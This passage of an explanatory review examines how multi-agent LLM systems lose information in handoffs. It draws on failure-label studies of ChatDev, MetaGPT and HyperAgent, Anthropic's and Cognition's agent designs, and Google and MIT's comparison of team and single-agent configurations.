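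The navigator found the function responsible, worked out that an uncaught exception was producing the long error, and wrote example code to catch it. Its message to the planner named the right file and function but left out the explanation and the proposed fix. The message also included an outline of the function, with dots in place of the part that handles unknown options. The planner then suggested investigating how to change the error handling, which the navigator had just done.

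HyperAgent uses a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to condense its helpers' logs for the planner. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that communication between the agents can lose details of what happened. It is unclear whether the summariser or the navigator wrote the message about pylint.

Cemri and colleagues labelled this run as acting against one's own reasoning rather than as withholding information. In a similar HyperAgent run, the navigator worked out a possible fix for a plotting library but sent the planner only code. They labelled that run as withholding information, and also as disobeying the assigned role because the navigator's job did not include proposing fixes. The 0.85 per cent share for withholding is therefore probably too low.

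Cemri and colleagues also report that withholding appears almost exclusively in failed runs, which suggests that it is especially harmful. But their percentages imply that it appeared in only one of 30 runs for ChatDev and one of 30 for MetaGPT. Given how often the two systems failed, there was about a two in five chance that both of these runs would fail even if withholding had no effect.

A system may still work better with its tasks divided among agents, even if their messages lose information. Phan and colleagues tested HyperAgent on 100 software faults, then removed one helper at a time and gave its tools to the planner. The full team fixed 27 faults at an average cost of $1.79. Without the navigator, it fixed 19 at an average cost of $2.21. They never removed all three helpers at once, so the test has no true single-agent baseline.

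The records also allow a rough comparison of documents with dialogue. Cemri and colleagues ran ChatDev and MetaGPT on the same 100 programming tasks with two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the smaller and older CodeLlama-7B. The table gives the number of runs with each label:

| | ChatDev, Qwen | MetaGPT, Qwen | ChatDev, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing conversation history | 1 | 0 | 46 | 23 |
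| Restarting the conversation | 2 | 0 | 50 | 9 |
| Failing to ask for clarification | 1 | 4 | 16 | 15 |
| Withholding information | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 2 | 12 | 42 | 40 |

With CodeLlama, MetaGPT's documents seem to have helped, but with Qwen, ChatDev has fewer of these labels, mainly because its agents rarely ignored each other. The choice of model mattered much more than whether the agents used documents or dialogue.

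When both used GPT-4o on the same tasks, MetaGPT had 60 to 68 per cent fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two groups but 1.56 times as many in checking. Cemri and colleagues attribute the difference in checking to ChatDev's separate phases for review and testing.

### Changing the prompts and the structure

Cemri and colleagues tried to repair two of the systems. In ChatDev, they had seen junior agents end a discussion before covering all the user's constraints. They rewrote the role descriptions so that only a superior could end a conversation, and told the testers to look for special cases. Separately, they changed the structure so that work could go back for revision until the chief technology officer agent approved it or the number of rounds reached a limit.

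On 32 programming tasks, ChatDev originally produced 8 working programs (25.0 per cent), compared with 11 (34.4 per cent) with the new descriptions and 13 (40.6 per cent) with the new structure. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the success rates were 89.6, 90.3 and 91.5 per cent, a gain of at most three problems. The looping version can use more computation, which the comparison doesn't control for.

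The other system was a pair of agents solving school maths problems with AG2, a toolkit for building agent teams. Cemri and colleagues ran 200 problems six times in each condition. With GPT-4, a clearer prompt with an instruction to check the answer raised accuracy from 84.75 to 89.75 per cent. A new team of a solver, a programmer and a verifier reached only 85.5 per cent, a gain that could be due to chance. With GPT-4o, each change raised accuracy from about 84 to 89 per cent.

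The changes also reduced the number of failure labels. Based on those labels, Cemri and colleagues concluded that new structures worked better than new prompts in both systems. In the maths test with GPT-4, however, the new prompt produced more correct answers than the new structure, so fewer failure labels do not reliably indicate more success.

None of these changes directly addressed what a report should contain. Cemri and colleagues suspect the underlying problem is that agents are bad at judging what other agents need to know. They point out that standard message formats don't solve this, because the failures occurred even when agents in the same system wrote to each other in ordinary language. Better message content or special training might help, but they tested neither.

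### Symptoms and causes

Cemri and colleagues did not give the same tasks to a single agent, so their counts cannot show how many of the failures came from dividing the work. An agent working alone can repeat steps, disobey the task or act against its own reasoning, and those three modes account for 41 per cent of the labels. Without the last of them, the share for misalignment between agents falls from 32 to 19 per cent. Some of those labels do belong there, as the pylint run shows, but the totals don't reveal how many. (Google and MIT's comparison of 260 agent configurations, which a later section covers, measures how errors grow in teams.)

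The totals also depend on which runs Cemri and colleagues collected. MetaGPT and ChatDev supplied 46 per cent of the runs and AG2 36 per cent, while HyperAgent supplied only 30 runs. Weak models add more to the totals because they fail in more ways. CodeLlama's 200 runs averaged about seven failure labels each, and Qwen's 200 averaged about two and a half. The strongest models used were GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best, so some of these failures may have become much rarer.

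A label such as "losing conversation history" describes a symptom. Cemri and colleagues note that a fact can be missing because the sender left it out, the reader ignored it or software cut it off. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for each failure because the causes can interact. It takes a controlled experiment, like the one on specialists' reports in a later section, to tell whether information never arrived or the reader misused it.

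The names of the groups can mislead in the same way. Cemri and colleagues place lost history under system design, yet with the same ChatDev design it appeared in 1 run with Qwen and 46 with CodeLlama. They argue that better models alone won't be enough, because even capable people fail when they are badly organised. Their repairs to ChatDev give this some support, since they raised success without changing the model. But the comparison between Qwen and CodeLlama suggests that better models can remove many of the failures.

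### Failures outside the agents' messages

Some handoffs fail before any agent can misread them. For *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) collected 22,848 closed reports that developers and users had filed on the public pages of 21 projects, including MetaGPT and ChatDev. Many were about other problems, such as access to a chat channel or a fault in a single agent, so the researchers filtered them with a language model and by hand. This left 944 reports about several agents working together.

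The most common problems were in orchestration and execution, meaning the software that coordinates the agents and runs their steps. The most frequent causes were faults in the workflow, in the connections to tools and in memory. In a report about CrewAI, a toolkit for agent teams, the manager agent sent its instructions as a set of named fields, but the software expected plain text and raised an error, so even a clear brief could fail to reach the executor. The developer who reported the fault proposed a consistent message format, which would fix the problem in a way that better summaries would not.

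Public reports probably overstate the share of such faults, because people are more likely to report a problem that produces an error message. When a planner never receives a useful detail, no error message appears, and the user may see only a poor answer. Developers also need to check the code that carries messages between agents, because a transcript of what the agents wrote may not reveal its faults.

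A plan can also fail when every message arrives and every executor carries out its step correctly. *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes planners that are too confident that a plan can reach its goal. The executors call the right tools and get valid results, but the results never contain the evidence the task requires, as with the advertised prices in the hotel example. There is no execution error to trigger a new plan.

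To catch such plans early, Wang and colleagues built a team with a planner, an executor and a diagnoser, which checks whether each result satisfies the plan. The three keep different memories. The planner remembers the steps that failed, the diagnoser those that succeeded, and the executor all of them. In every round the planner proposes several plans, and each agent scores them and predicts how the other two would score them. For each plan, the agent then calculates

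s = log e − log ē,

where e is its own score and ē is the average score it predicts for the others. If an agent gives a plan 0.8 and expects the others to give it 0.4 on average, s is about 0.69. If the scores match, s is zero. The team prefers plans whose scores stay stable from one point of view to another. It also records cases where the planner's own favourite was a different plan, and uses them to guide later rounds.

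Wang and colleagues report that this raised success by an average of 9.75 per cent on six benchmarks. The extra scoring takes computation, which may account for part of the gain. An agent predicts another agent's score from the other agent's role description and its own memory, so the prediction cannot draw on facts that only the other agent remembers. If none of the three has any information about hotel fees, they may all agree that looking up the advertised prices is a good plan.

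## Anthropic's research system and Cognition's coding agent

Companies that sell agents probably see far more runs than the 1,642 that Cemri and colleagues labelled, but they publish much less about them. In June 2025, two of them gave developers seemingly opposite advice, one day apart. Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, argued that most people should not build teams of agents. Anthropic described the team of agents behind Research, a feature of its assistant Claude, and reported that it did far better than a single agent.

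Anthropic's agents mostly collect facts, while Cognition's change a program. Each change involves choices that all the other changes have to be consistent with.

### How the research system works

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that assesses how complex a user's question is and chooses which tools and how many subagents to use. The agent then saves its plan to a memory outside its context, because the software cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens. If the plan were lost partway through, the agent might have no record of what it was meant to find.

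The lead agent next writes the briefs and starts the subagents, usually three to five at once. Anthropic has published some of the lead agent's instructions. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Anthropic instructs the agent to do any quick first investigation itself and leave extensive tool use to the subagents. This keeps most of the raw search results out of the lead agent's context.

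Each subagent searches independently in its own context window. It starts with short, broad queries, evaluates the results, looks for gaps and chooses the next query. When it has enough information, it condenses its findings and sends them to the lead agent.

Such summaries are 1,000 to 2,000 tokens long, so five of them would use at most 10,000 tokens, or 5 per cent of the lead agent's 200,000-token limit. That leaves room for many rounds of searching. After each round, the lead agent combines the findings and decides whether it needs more. If so, it creates more subagents or changes its strategy. It has to judge whether it needs more from the subagents' reports, so it may stop too early if a subagent missed something and didn't mention any doubt.

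Once the lead agent has enough information, a citation agent receives the research report and the documents, and matches each statement to the passage that supports it. Because it has the documents, it could notice if a subagent had misquoted a page.

The citation agent is much less likely to notice an omission. In the hotel example, it would find and cite the page that advertises a room at $140. The user would then have the correct price and citation but still not know about the $40 fee.

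The lead agent waits for every subagent in a group to finish before it does anything else. Anthropic chose this because it makes coordination simpler, but the lead agent can't redirect a subagent that has gone the wrong way, and one slow search can hold up the whole team. The subagents can't coordinate with each other either, so if one discovers that the user's question rests on a mistake, the others carry on searching.

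The clearest benefit of the design is speed. Anthropic's early agents searched one source after another. Running subagents in parallel, each using three or more tools at once, cut the time for complex questions by up to 90 per cent.

### A 90 per cent gain with more tokens

Anthropic compared the team with a single agent on an internal set of research questions. The team used Claude Opus 4 as its lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 for its subagents, and it outperformed Claude Opus 4 alone by 90.2 per cent. A stronger model can't explain the gain, because the single agent used Opus, the stronger of the two, for all of its work.

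The percentage is presumably relative, so if the single agent scored 0.40, the team scored 0.76. Anthropic doesn't give the scores. If the maximum was 1, the single agent can't have scored above about 0.53, because 1.902 times anything higher would exceed the maximum. The single agent therefore left a lot of room for improvement, which might not be true on easier questions or with newer models.

One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The team divided the companies among subagents and found the answer, but the single agent ran its searches one at a time and failed.

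This question suits a team unusually well. If there are 60 companies and each takes one 5,000-token page, the pages total 300,000 tokens, too many for a 200,000-token context window. The companies can also be researched independently, because finding one company's board members doesn't require knowing another's. The lead agent can specify in advance that each report should be a list of names, so a subagent can discard nearly all of a page without losing anything the answer needs.

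Anthropic also reports that, in its products, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team about 15 times as many. A team therefore uses roughly 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent. These figures are averages, and the ratio on the internal test may have been different.

A separate analysis suggests how much this could matter. Anthropic looked at what predicted success on BrowseComp, the set of hard research questions that Xia and colleagues also used. The number of tokens explained 80 per cent of the variance in performance. The usual measure for this is

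R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where yᵢ is an observed score, ŷᵢ is the score predicted from the number of tokens, and ȳ is the average of all the scores. With an R² of 0.8, the squared errors of the predictions add up to only a fifth of what they would be if one had guessed the average every time. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised the figure to 95 per cent.

These figures make it hard to credit the 90.2 per cent gain to the division of roles. The team probably used several times as many tokens as the single agent, and on a similar task, token use predicted most of the differences in performance. A single agent using as many tokens as the team might have achieved much of the same gain. Anthropic largely accepts this, writing that teams work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem".

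Dividing the work can still be useful. A single agent may be unable to make good use of so many tokens, because its context fills up and, as Xia and colleagues found, it tends to give up as its record grows. Anthropic argues that separate context windows let a system keep working after a single agent would have reached its limit. But a system can also use more tokens without dividing the work into roles. An agent can compact its record and continue, which worked about as well as subagents in the tests by Xia and colleagues, or several agents can each attempt the whole question. Only a comparison with equal token budgets, like the one on customer service in a later section, can separate the effect of the roles from that of the extra tokens.

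The 80 per cent figure is also a correlation. An agent that keeps searching uses more tokens and finds more answers, but forcing an agent that has lost track of its task to write another 50,000 tokens might achieve nothing. Upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 also improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

Anthropic recommends using teams of agents only for tasks valuable enough to justify the cost of the tokens.

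### Short briefs and duplicated searches

At first, Anthropic let the lead agent write short briefs such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent took this to mean the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

The duplication could do more harm by misleading the lead agent than by wasting tokens. The lead agent would receive two reports that agreed and might take this as confirmation, even though both came from the same searches.

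Anthropic's remedy was to have the lead agent include in every brief an objective, a format for the answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task. A capable subagent might guess the objective from a short brief, but it can't guess the limits, because they depend on what the lead agent has asked the other subagents to do.

Early lead agents also sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question, so Anthropic added rules of thumb to the instructions for how much work different questions need. Finding a simple fact takes one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls. A direct comparison may take two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each. Complex research may need more than ten subagents with clearly separate responsibilities.

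Longer messages do not always help. Some of Anthropic's early agents distracted each other with too many updates. To write a useful brief, the lead agent has to work out which facts change what the subagent should do, and include them.

People who tested the early system also noticed that the agents consistently chose websites written to rank highly in search engines over better sources that ranked lower, such as academic papers and personal blogs. A lead agent reading only condensed findings would have had trouble spotting this, because a fact from a poor website can look like a fact from a good one. Anthropic added advice on judging sources to the instructions, which helped.

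Anthropic avoids summaries for some results. A subagent saves its work to a file and sends the lead agent only a short reference to it. The lead agent doesn't have to copy long text into its context, and whoever opens the file gets exactly what the subagent wrote. Anthropic recommends this especially for code, reports and charts. The file serves the same purpose as the travel team's shared notebook, but it helps only if the lead agent has a reason to open it.

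### The Flappy Bird example

Cognition's June 2025 essay "Don't Build Multi-Agents", by co-founder Walden Yan, bases its argument on two principles, as summarised in *Cognition / Devin*, a guide to the company's ideas. The first is that agents should share their full traces (records), not just individual messages. The second is that actions carry implicit decisions, so agents that act separately may make conflicting decisions. Yan recommends ruling out any design that breaks either principle unless there is a good reason for an exception.

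Yan's example is a copy of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player steers a bird through gaps between green pipes. A planner assigns the moving background, with its green pipes and collision areas, to one agent and the bird to another.

The pipe agent builds something that looks like Super Mario Bros., another game with green pipes. The bird agent draws a bird that belongs in neither game. Each agent has roughly followed its brief, but the planner has to combine two pieces that don't go together.

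Sending both agents the user's original request would tell them which game it is, but Yan argues that this is not enough in a real product, where the user and the main agent may have exchanged many messages. The main agent will also have read files and received answers to its questions, and any of these can change what a task means. If the user said in a later message that the game should take place at night, an agent that received only the first request would still draw a blue sky.

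The planner could even give both agents its full record, so that they know about the night sky and everything else that happened before the work was split. But Yan explains in jxnl.co's interview *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) that agents working in parallel can still clash, because neither can see what the other is doing.

Suppose the pipe agent leaves gaps 100 pixels high and the bird agent draws a bird 120 pixels tall. Each size is reasonable on its own, but the bird cannot fit through the gaps. The hotel fee was on the page all along, whereas the pipe agent chose the gap size after the planner had written its briefs, so even a perfect brief could not have included it.

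The planner could have chosen both sizes in advance, much as MetaGPT's architect writes down how the parts of a program connect before the engineer starts. Yan takes a similar view of planning, in which an agent that commits to a structure early doesn't have to keep summarising its intentions for others. Planning ahead works for decisions the planner can foresee, but a large program involves thousands of small ones, about style, unusual inputs and which existing functions to use, and no planner will list them all.

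Yan prefers to run the agents in sequence. After the pipe agent finishes, the bird agent reads its full record, including the 100-pixel gap, before drawing anything. This removes the conflict but loses the speed of working in parallel. The result is close to a single agent with one continuous record, the design Yan recommends by default.

On a long task, that record eventually outgrows the context window. Yan suggests using a separate model to compress the history into its key details, events and decisions. Cognition trained a smaller model to do this and found it hard to get right. Once the full record no longer fits, Cognition has to decide what a later reader will need, as everyone else does.

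The essay also gives an example from programming tools. In 2024, many of them had a large model describe a change in words and a small model rewrite the file to match, so the large model acted as planner and the small one as executor. The small model often misread slight ambiguities in the description and made the wrong edit. By 2025, a single model more often decided on the change and made it.

Yan describes what can go wrong but doesn't measure how often it does. The Flappy Bird failure is a hypothetical example. Yan argues that such failures happen because working with others requires keeping track of what they know and what they need to be told, and the models of 2025 were not yet good at this. Cemri and colleagues came to suspect the same after reading their records.

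Anthropic's own account gives a good example of the problem. One subagent researched the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others researched the supply chains of 2025, because each had decided, without saying so, what "the semiconductor shortage" meant. The damage was limited because the lead agent could discard a report or order another search, but a program with two incompatible halves is harder to fix.

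### One agent writes and the others advise

In April 2026, ten months after telling people not to build teams, Cognition (2026) announced that it had added several to Devin. Cognition describes them as a narrower class of designs in which agents "contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded". One agent makes all the changes to the code, one after another, while other agents may read, review or advise.

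Customers were part of the reason, according to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), a summary of Yan's new essay. Use of Devin had grown about eightfold in six months, even among Cognition's most cautious business customers. People were running several agents at once, and the bottleneck had become managing them and checking their work. The best models were also getting more expensive, so it was attractive to use them for only part of a task.

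The rule follows from Yan's second principle. Two agents that both write may choose different sizes for the pipes and the bird. If one agent writes and another only comments, the writer can reject any comment that doesn't fit, so the program contains only the writer's decisions.

A similar rule was already common in 2025. Yan pointed out that Claude Code used its subagents only to answer questions, such as where a function appears in a project, and not to write code. Even this is risky, because two subagents may return contradictory answers and the main agent will not have the evidence to choose between them.

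Cognition also tried having a small, fast model do the work and decide when to consult a larger one. Cognition had to decide how much of the small model's context to send with each question. If the small model selected what to send, it might leave out something important, since it was the one that needed help. The best simple solution was to send the entire context and encourage broad questions such as "what should I do?". A narrow question relies on the small model's assessment of what matters, which may be wrong.

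Sometimes even the whole context is not enough, because the small model has never opened the file that contains the answer. By default, the larger model would guess, but Cognition found it better for the larger model to tell the small one to read the file and ask again. The larger model must first detect that something is missing, which is easier with the full record because it shows which files the small model has read.

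Cognition was only partly satisfied with the results. SWE-1.5, the small model it had trained for speed, was too poor at recognising when it needed help. The arrangement worked better when both models were strong, with Claude and GPT models consulting each other on whatever each did best.

### A reviewer without the coder's context

Cognition's coding agent, Devin, submits each change to a program as a pull request, a proposal to be checked before it becomes part of the program. A separate agent, Devin Review, then looks for mistakes. Cognition reports that Devin Review finds an average of two bugs in each pull request Devin writes. About 58 per cent of these are severe, such as errors in logic, unusual cases that the code doesn't handle, or security holes.

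The reviewer gets the changed lines and reads whatever else it needs from the program. It starts with none of the coder's context, including the user's instructions and the coder's reasoning. Cognition reports that the review works better this way, although its first principle was that agents should share their full records.

One of its explanations is context dilution. After hours of work, a coding agent has a context full of commands, abandoned ideas and errors it has already fixed. The reviewer has a short context, so it can give more attention to the code.

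Another is independence. A reviewer that doesn't know what the code is supposed to do has to work it out from the code, and may question something the coder took for granted. For example, if the user asks for an insecure way of storing passwords, the coder follows the instruction, but a reviewer that never received it may report the security hole.

Cognition could test which explanation matters more by giving the reviewer a half-page summary of the coder's reasoning. The context would still be short, so if the reviewer then found fewer bugs, independence would be the more likely cause. If dilution is the main cause, the benefit of a fresh reviewer may shrink, because the newest models are less affected by long contexts.

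Withholding the record does less harm here than it did in the Flappy Bird example. The reviewer doesn't depend on the coder's description of the work, because it has the finished code, which contains the coder's decisions. It lacks only the reasons for them. The coder still has those reasons, so Cognition has it decide which of the reported bugs to fix. Without this step, the two agents might get stuck in a loop, contradict the user or start work nobody asked for. Cognition found that current models choose reasonably which bugs to fix when they have instructions written for the purpose.

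Cognition's bug counts show that the reviewer finds bugs, but they don't include how many a reviewer with the coder's context would have found, how many reports were false alarms, or how many bugs both agents missed. Review also takes extra computation, especially as the two agents often go through several rounds and find new bugs each time. A single agent that cleared its context and reread its code might do just as well, since a fresh context matters more here than a different role. If the coder and the reviewer have similar gaps in their training, both may overlook the same mistake.

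### Managers, child agents and very large teams

Cognition has also partly returned to teams that work in parallel. For jobs that take a week or span many pull requests, a manager Devin divides the job, starts child Devins, follows their progress and combines the results. The children run at the same time, each on its own virtual machine.

This fits awkwardly with the rule of one writing agent, since several children may be writing code at once. The arrangement makes most sense if the manager gives the children parts of the job that hardly affect each other, such as different services to update. Each part then still has only one writer, but the children can make conflicting decisions where the parts meet, as the pipe agent and the bird agent did.

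Cognition lists communication between child agents among its unsolved problems. If one child agent discovers something that should change what the others are doing, it needs a way to tell them without overloading them with detail. Anthropic described almost the same problem in June 2025, when its subagents could not coordinate during a search. Cognition prefers a clear hierarchy and regards loosely organised networks of agents that negotiate with each other as mostly a distraction.

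Laboratories now run far larger teams. About 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). They reached the solution about 88 hours after the first one started, according to an OpenAI statement that Willison (2026) quotes. Those figures show little about how the agents shared their findings. However, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a version of the proof that a computer can check, so nobody has to trust the agents' summaries of each other's work to know that the proof is correct.

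### Where the two companies agree

Anthropic and Cognition disagreed less than their headlines suggested. In the same post that reported the 90.2 per cent gain, Anthropic warned that teams are a poor fit for work in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other. It gave programming as an example, because most programming tasks have fewer parts that agents can do in parallel than research does, and agents were not yet good at delegating to each other in real time. According to the blog gu-log (2026), Anthropic had published a guide by January 2026 arguing that most people don't need several agents.

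Cognition, for its part, accepts that extra agents are useful for reading. Both companies let subagents search through large amounts of material and return only what matters, and both want one agent to make the decisions that hold the result together. In Anthropic's system that is the lead agent, which combines the findings. In Cognition's it is the agent that writes the code. (Google and MIT's comparison of 260 configurations, in the next section, tests more systematically which tasks gain from a team.)

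Anthropic and Cognition differ more over what agents should share. Anthropic relies on better briefs and on files, while Cognition's default is to share the whole record. Each company has an agent that departs from its usual approach, and both exceptions make sense given the agents' jobs. Cognition's reviewer does not get the whole record. It has to judge the code, and the coder's reasons for writing it might persuade the reviewer to accept a mistake. Anthropic's citation agent receives the documents as well as the report, which is closer to what Cognition recommends. It needs the documents to compare the report's statements with their sources.

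Both companies sell the products they are reporting on. Anthropic earns money from the tokens that its agent teams use, and Cognition has started charging for Devin Review. Their accounts are more believable because they include unflattering facts, such as the fifteenfold token use and the failure of SWE-1.5 as a model that asks for help. Other developers can try Anthropic's published prompts, but they can't repeat the comparison behind the 90.2 per cent figure because the test is internal.

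## Google and MIT's comparison of 260 agent configurations

Anthropic compared one team with one agent on a private set of questions. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Google, MIT and elsewhere, is a much broader comparison that uses public benchmarks and models from three companies. It examines when a team does better or worse than a strong single agent. Each configuration is one model working in one arrangement of agents on one benchmark. The first version of the paper, posted in December 2025, covered 180 configurations, and the version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* covers 260.

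### Who may send messages to whom

The study compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In the independent team, three agents work separately and a final step combines their results. The centralised team is a planner–executor system in which a planner exchanges messages with three executors that can't contact each other. In the decentralised team, three agents all exchange messages with each other over several rounds of debate. The hybrid team also has a planner, but its executors can send each other a limited number of messages.

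The table gives averages over the first 180 configurations:

| | Who may exchange messages | Turns per task | Extra turns | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | – | 7.2 | – | 46.6% |
| Independent | Nobody | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | Every agent with every other | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
| Centralised | Planner with each executor | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | Planner with each executor, and some executors with each other | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

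Kim and colleagues call the extra turns coordination overhead and calculate it as

O = (T_team − T_single) / T_single × 100%,

where T is the number of turns. For the centralised team this is (27.7 − 7.2) / 7.2, or 285 per cent. Messages don't account for all of it. The independent team's agents never communicate, yet it has an overhead of 58 per cent because three agents take more turns than one.

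On average, the centralised team solved about as many tasks as a single agent but took nearly four times as many turns. Results varied widely between tasks.

### Benchmarks, models and budgets

The study uses six benchmarks:

- Finance Agent has 50 questions for an entry-level financial analyst. A typical question would take an expert 15 to 30 minutes.
- BrowseComp-Plus has 100 research questions that require information from several websites.
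- WorkBench has 100 office tasks, such as handling email and calendars.
- PlanCraft has 100 tasks in the game Minecraft, where the agent must make an item from the materials it has.
- SWE-bench Verified supplies 20 of its 500 software repair tasks.
- Terminal-Bench supplies 20 of its 86 command-line tasks.

The nine models are GPT-5 and its smaller versions GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. Running all nine in five arrangements on the first four benchmarks gives 180 configurations. The other 80 come from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, which were added later and run with every model except Sonnet 3.7.

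All the arrangements had the same prompts and tools. Kim and colleagues also tried to match their token budgets, and report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task for each arrangement. At that average, a single agent had about 667 tokens per turn and a centralised team had 173. Messages between agents used part of the budget, which left fewer tokens for the task itself.

The budgets were probably less equal than this suggests. The single agent could take at most 10 steps, while the centralised team could take up to 45 (five rounds of up to three steps for each of three executors). Kim and colleagues calculated 67.7 successes per thousand tokens for single agents and 21.5 for centralised teams. Since the two solved almost the same share of tasks, the teams must have used about three times as many tokens by that count. *PACE* classes the study's budgets as only approximately matched.

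*PACE* also proposes a rule for reading such comparisons. If a single agent matches a team while using no more computation, the result rules out a gain from teamwork. To show a gain, the team has to beat a single agent that had at least as much computation. In Google and MIT's comparison, any extra computation went to the teams, so their losses are more convincing than their wins.

### Financial questions and Minecraft recipes

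The centralised team's results varied enormously from one benchmark to another:

| | Single agent | Centralised team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | 31.9% | 0% |
| WorkBench | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 48.8% | 47.5% | −3% |
| Terminal-Bench | 31.3% | 25.0% | −20% |
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50% |

The fall on Terminal-Bench could be partly chance, because each model attempted only 20 tasks. The changes on Finance Agent and PlanCraft are too large to attribute to chance, and scores for the other kinds of team changed in the same direction on both benchmarks. On PlanCraft, the hybrid team solved 34.6 per cent of tasks, the decentralised team 33.2 and the independent team 17.0.

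Records of individual runs help to explain the difference. In one crafting task, a single agent takes three turns to look up the recipe, put the materials in place and craft the item. In the centralised team, one executor looks up the recipe, another checks the materials and a third crafts the item. The first two jobs take a single agent almost no effort, but in the team each needs a brief and a report.

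Dividing the job also adds the risk that a report about the stock of materials will go out of date before anyone uses it, because every crafting action changes the stock. Suppose one executor reports eight planks and another then uses six. A third executor whose plan needs eight will fail, even though the report was accurate and complete. Better summaries would not prevent this. The executors would have to work in sequence or check the stock again, which would remove most of the benefit of dividing the job.

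In the financial example, a single agent runs its searches one at a time and covers too little material. The team's executors search in parallel, and the planner combines what they find. One agent might study a company's revenue while others study its costs and market. Each can start without the others' results, and their searches don't change the documents. Anthropic's question about company boards suited a team for the same reasons.

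The planner may account for only part of the improvement on the financial tasks, though. The independent team, whose three agents never exchanged a message, improved on the single agent by about 57 per cent, solving roughly 55 per cent of the tasks. That is a gain of about 20 percentage points, compared with 28 for the centralised team. The independent team's gain could come from wider searching or simply from having three attempts.

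The study has no baseline in which a single agent tries each question several times and combines its answers. Such a baseline would separate these explanations. *PACE* examined 123 comparisons from published studies in which a team beat one attempt by a single agent. In 53 of them, the lead disappeared once the single agent could make several attempts.

Communication between agents was more useful on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of web research, where the independent team did 35 per cent worse than a single agent and the centralised team matched it. Combining separate answers at the end is apparently a poor way to do this kind of research, and a planner that reads the reports and sends out new briefs avoids most of the loss.

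### What the 17.2 and 4.4 figures mean

The study's most quoted figures are for "error amplification", which Kim and Liu (2026) describe in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a post on Google's research blog, as the rate at which one agent's mistake spreads to the final result. They report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4. A reader could easily take the first figure to mean that an independent team gets 17 times as many tasks wrong as a single agent.

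That is arithmetically impossible. Single agents failed on 53.4 per cent of the tasks in the first four benchmarks, and 17.2 times that is more than 900 per cent. The ratio of failure rates,

E_team / E_single,

is 63.0 / 53.4, or 1.18, for the independent team and 1.01 for the centralised team. By Kim and colleagues' own task-level estimate, teams make about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many errors as single agents.

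The larger figures are trace-level estimates, taken from the record of a run. They reflect the many extra steps a team takes, any of which can go wrong, and don't measure how often the user receives a wrong answer. The estimates were 7.8 for decentralised teams and 5.1 for hybrid teams. The order is at least plausible, since the teams with a planner to check the others' work have the lowest figures.

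Kim and colleagues also recorded "context omission", where an agent fails to use a fact already established in the run. The rate was between 15.8 and 25.2 per cent for single agents, 24.1 per cent for independent teams, 11.2 per cent for decentralised teams and 8.3 per cent for centralised teams. They credit the centralised teams' low rate to the planner, which brings the executors' findings together.

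This is good evidence that a planner can help a team retain facts that its members have reported. It is weaker evidence about facts that they never report, such as the hotel fee, because the count may not include them.

### Where the 45 per cent threshold comes from

The published title refers to a different result. Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, an equation that predicts the share of tasks each configuration will solve. Its inputs include the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents and the single agent's score on the same benchmark. The part that produces the threshold is

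P = … + 0.250 B + 0.040 A − 0.236 AB + …,

where P is the predicted performance, B is the single agent's score and A is the logarithm of one plus the number of agents. Both A and B are in standard units, so zero means the average and one means a standard deviation above it.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, who tested the threshold in customer service conversations, set out the calculation. If A goes up by one unit, P changes by

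0.040 − 0.236 B.

For a single agent one standard deviation below the average, B is −1 and the change is +0.276, so more agents help. For one standard deviation above the average, the change is −0.196 and more agents do harm. The two effects cancel at

B = 0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.17.

Kim and colleagues convert this to a single-agent score of about 45 per cent. The equation predicts that adding agents will improve results below that score and worsen them above it.

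The threshold is very close to the study's average single-agent score, which was also about 45 per cent. The equation mostly reflects teams' tendency to help where a single agent did worse than average on these six benchmarks. A different mix of easy and hard tasks might well give a different threshold.

There are good reasons to expect some such pattern. A single agent that already solves most tasks leaves few failures for a team to correct, while the cost of coordination remains. *PACE* derives a threshold from a simple model of agents discussing an answer. In each round, an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability a, and an agent with a right answer switches to a wrong one with probability b. If a share p of the agents start out right, the round changes that share by

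(1 − p)a − pb.

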